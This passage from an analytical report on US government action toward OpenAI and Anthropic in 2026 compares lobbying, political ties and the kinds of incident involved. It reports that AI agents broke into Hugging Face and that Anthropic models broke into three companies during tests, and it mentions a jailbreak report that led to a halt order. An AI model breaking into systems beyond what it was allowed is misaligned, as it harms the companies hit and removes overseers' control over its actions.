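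The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, is the only agency known to be investigating the industry as a whole. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. Companies can keep training and selling their models while under investigation.

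Critics in both parties blamed the mild response on money and friendship. Steve Bannon complained of "too cozy a relationship between the companies and the staff", and Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, said Trump was absent because he thought the companies' owners were on his side. Rozen and Alper, who reported both remarks for Reuters, put technology donations to Trump's 2024 campaign and his super PAC at over $300 million. The critics may be right, but they gave no example of an official who wanted to halt OpenAI and held back. Anthropic was treated just as mildly, although it hadn't courted Trump as OpenAI had.

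### Three ways to read the cases

The table adds each company's lobbying in the relevant quarter, from the totals given earlier.

Government action towards OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

| Firm and case | Trigger | Tool | Duration | Lobbying that quarter | Political ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Pentagon designation | refusal to allow two military uses | two procurement laws | from March; a court ended one designation in August, the other stands | $1.56 million | critic of the administration |
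| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | jailbreak report; refusal to withdraw Fable | "is-informed" letter | June 12 to 30 | $1.97 million | open hostility; new Republican lobbyists |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | advanced capabilities before launch | informal request | from June 26; end date unclear | $1.20 million | president a major Trump donor |
| OpenAI, July disclosure | agents broke into Hugging Face | no known halt order; voluntary framework and accord | n/a | $1.53 million | as above |
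| Anthropic, July disclosure | models broke into three companies | no known halt order; voluntary framework and accord | n/a | $2.11 million | uneasy truce since the end of June |

**Do political ties protect companies?** In the first half of 2026, the government blacklisted Anthropic, which lacked friends in the White House, and ordered it to halt, while a company that had such friends received a request. Anthropic had made little effort to fit in, hiring several of Biden's AI officials, including Ben Buchanan, and dropping two law firms that settled with Trump. The June halt order may even have helped the officials responsible, since it reportedly revived Lutnick's standing.

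The July cases fit less well, because Anthropic's break-ins brought no order either. Its promise to cooperate might explain that, but then good relations would depend on behaviour that any company could adopt without donating. Meta's experience also suggests that friendship has limits. Mark Zuckerberg gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration and promoted a Republican to run Meta's global affairs, but Kahn reports that he couldn't get Trump to drop the government's antitrust case. There is better evidence that hostility exposes a company to punishment than that friendship shields one from a justified order.

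Anthropic's record shows that a bigger lobbying budget doesn't guarantee protection from the government, but it doesn't show that spending has no effect. Anthropic spent more partly because it was in trouble, and comparing two companies can't show what would have happened if it had spent less. The order might have come sooner or lasted longer. Lobbying totals also leave out the gifts most likely to matter to a president. OpenAI spent less on lobbyists, but Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave Trump's super PAC $25 million in 2025, more than ten times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in its most expensive quarter.

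**Officials may react to the kind of incident.** This explanation covers more of the pattern, since it accounts for the equal treatment of the two companies in July. In June, officials thought foreign attackers could misuse a product already on the market. Officials could name the product, and they had a law about foreigners' access to technology. The July break-ins happened in tests, and the companies disclosed them afterwards. Officials had no single product to withdraw, and it was harder to say what an order should stop.

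But if this reading is right, officials weren't ranking incidents by the harm done. They acted in June on a demonstration that had hurt nobody, but issued no order in July after real break-ins. The June letter had covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar letter could have disrupted a company's internal use of a dangerous model. Kessler had told Congress that same month that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". The kind of incident also can't explain why GPT-5.5 stayed on sale in June if it could do what Fable did, unless officials didn't yet know that it could.

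How a company responded to the government's first request probably mattered too. In June the government asked OpenAI and Anthropic each to hold back a model. OpenAI agreed, Anthropic refused, and only Anthropic received an order. A former Trump official told Fox Business that the president is friendly to business up to a point but will force a company that is slow to deal with a problem. We can't yet separate this explanation from political favour. No refusal by a well-connected company became public in 2026, so we don't know whether Lutnick would have sent the same letter to one of the president's largest donors.
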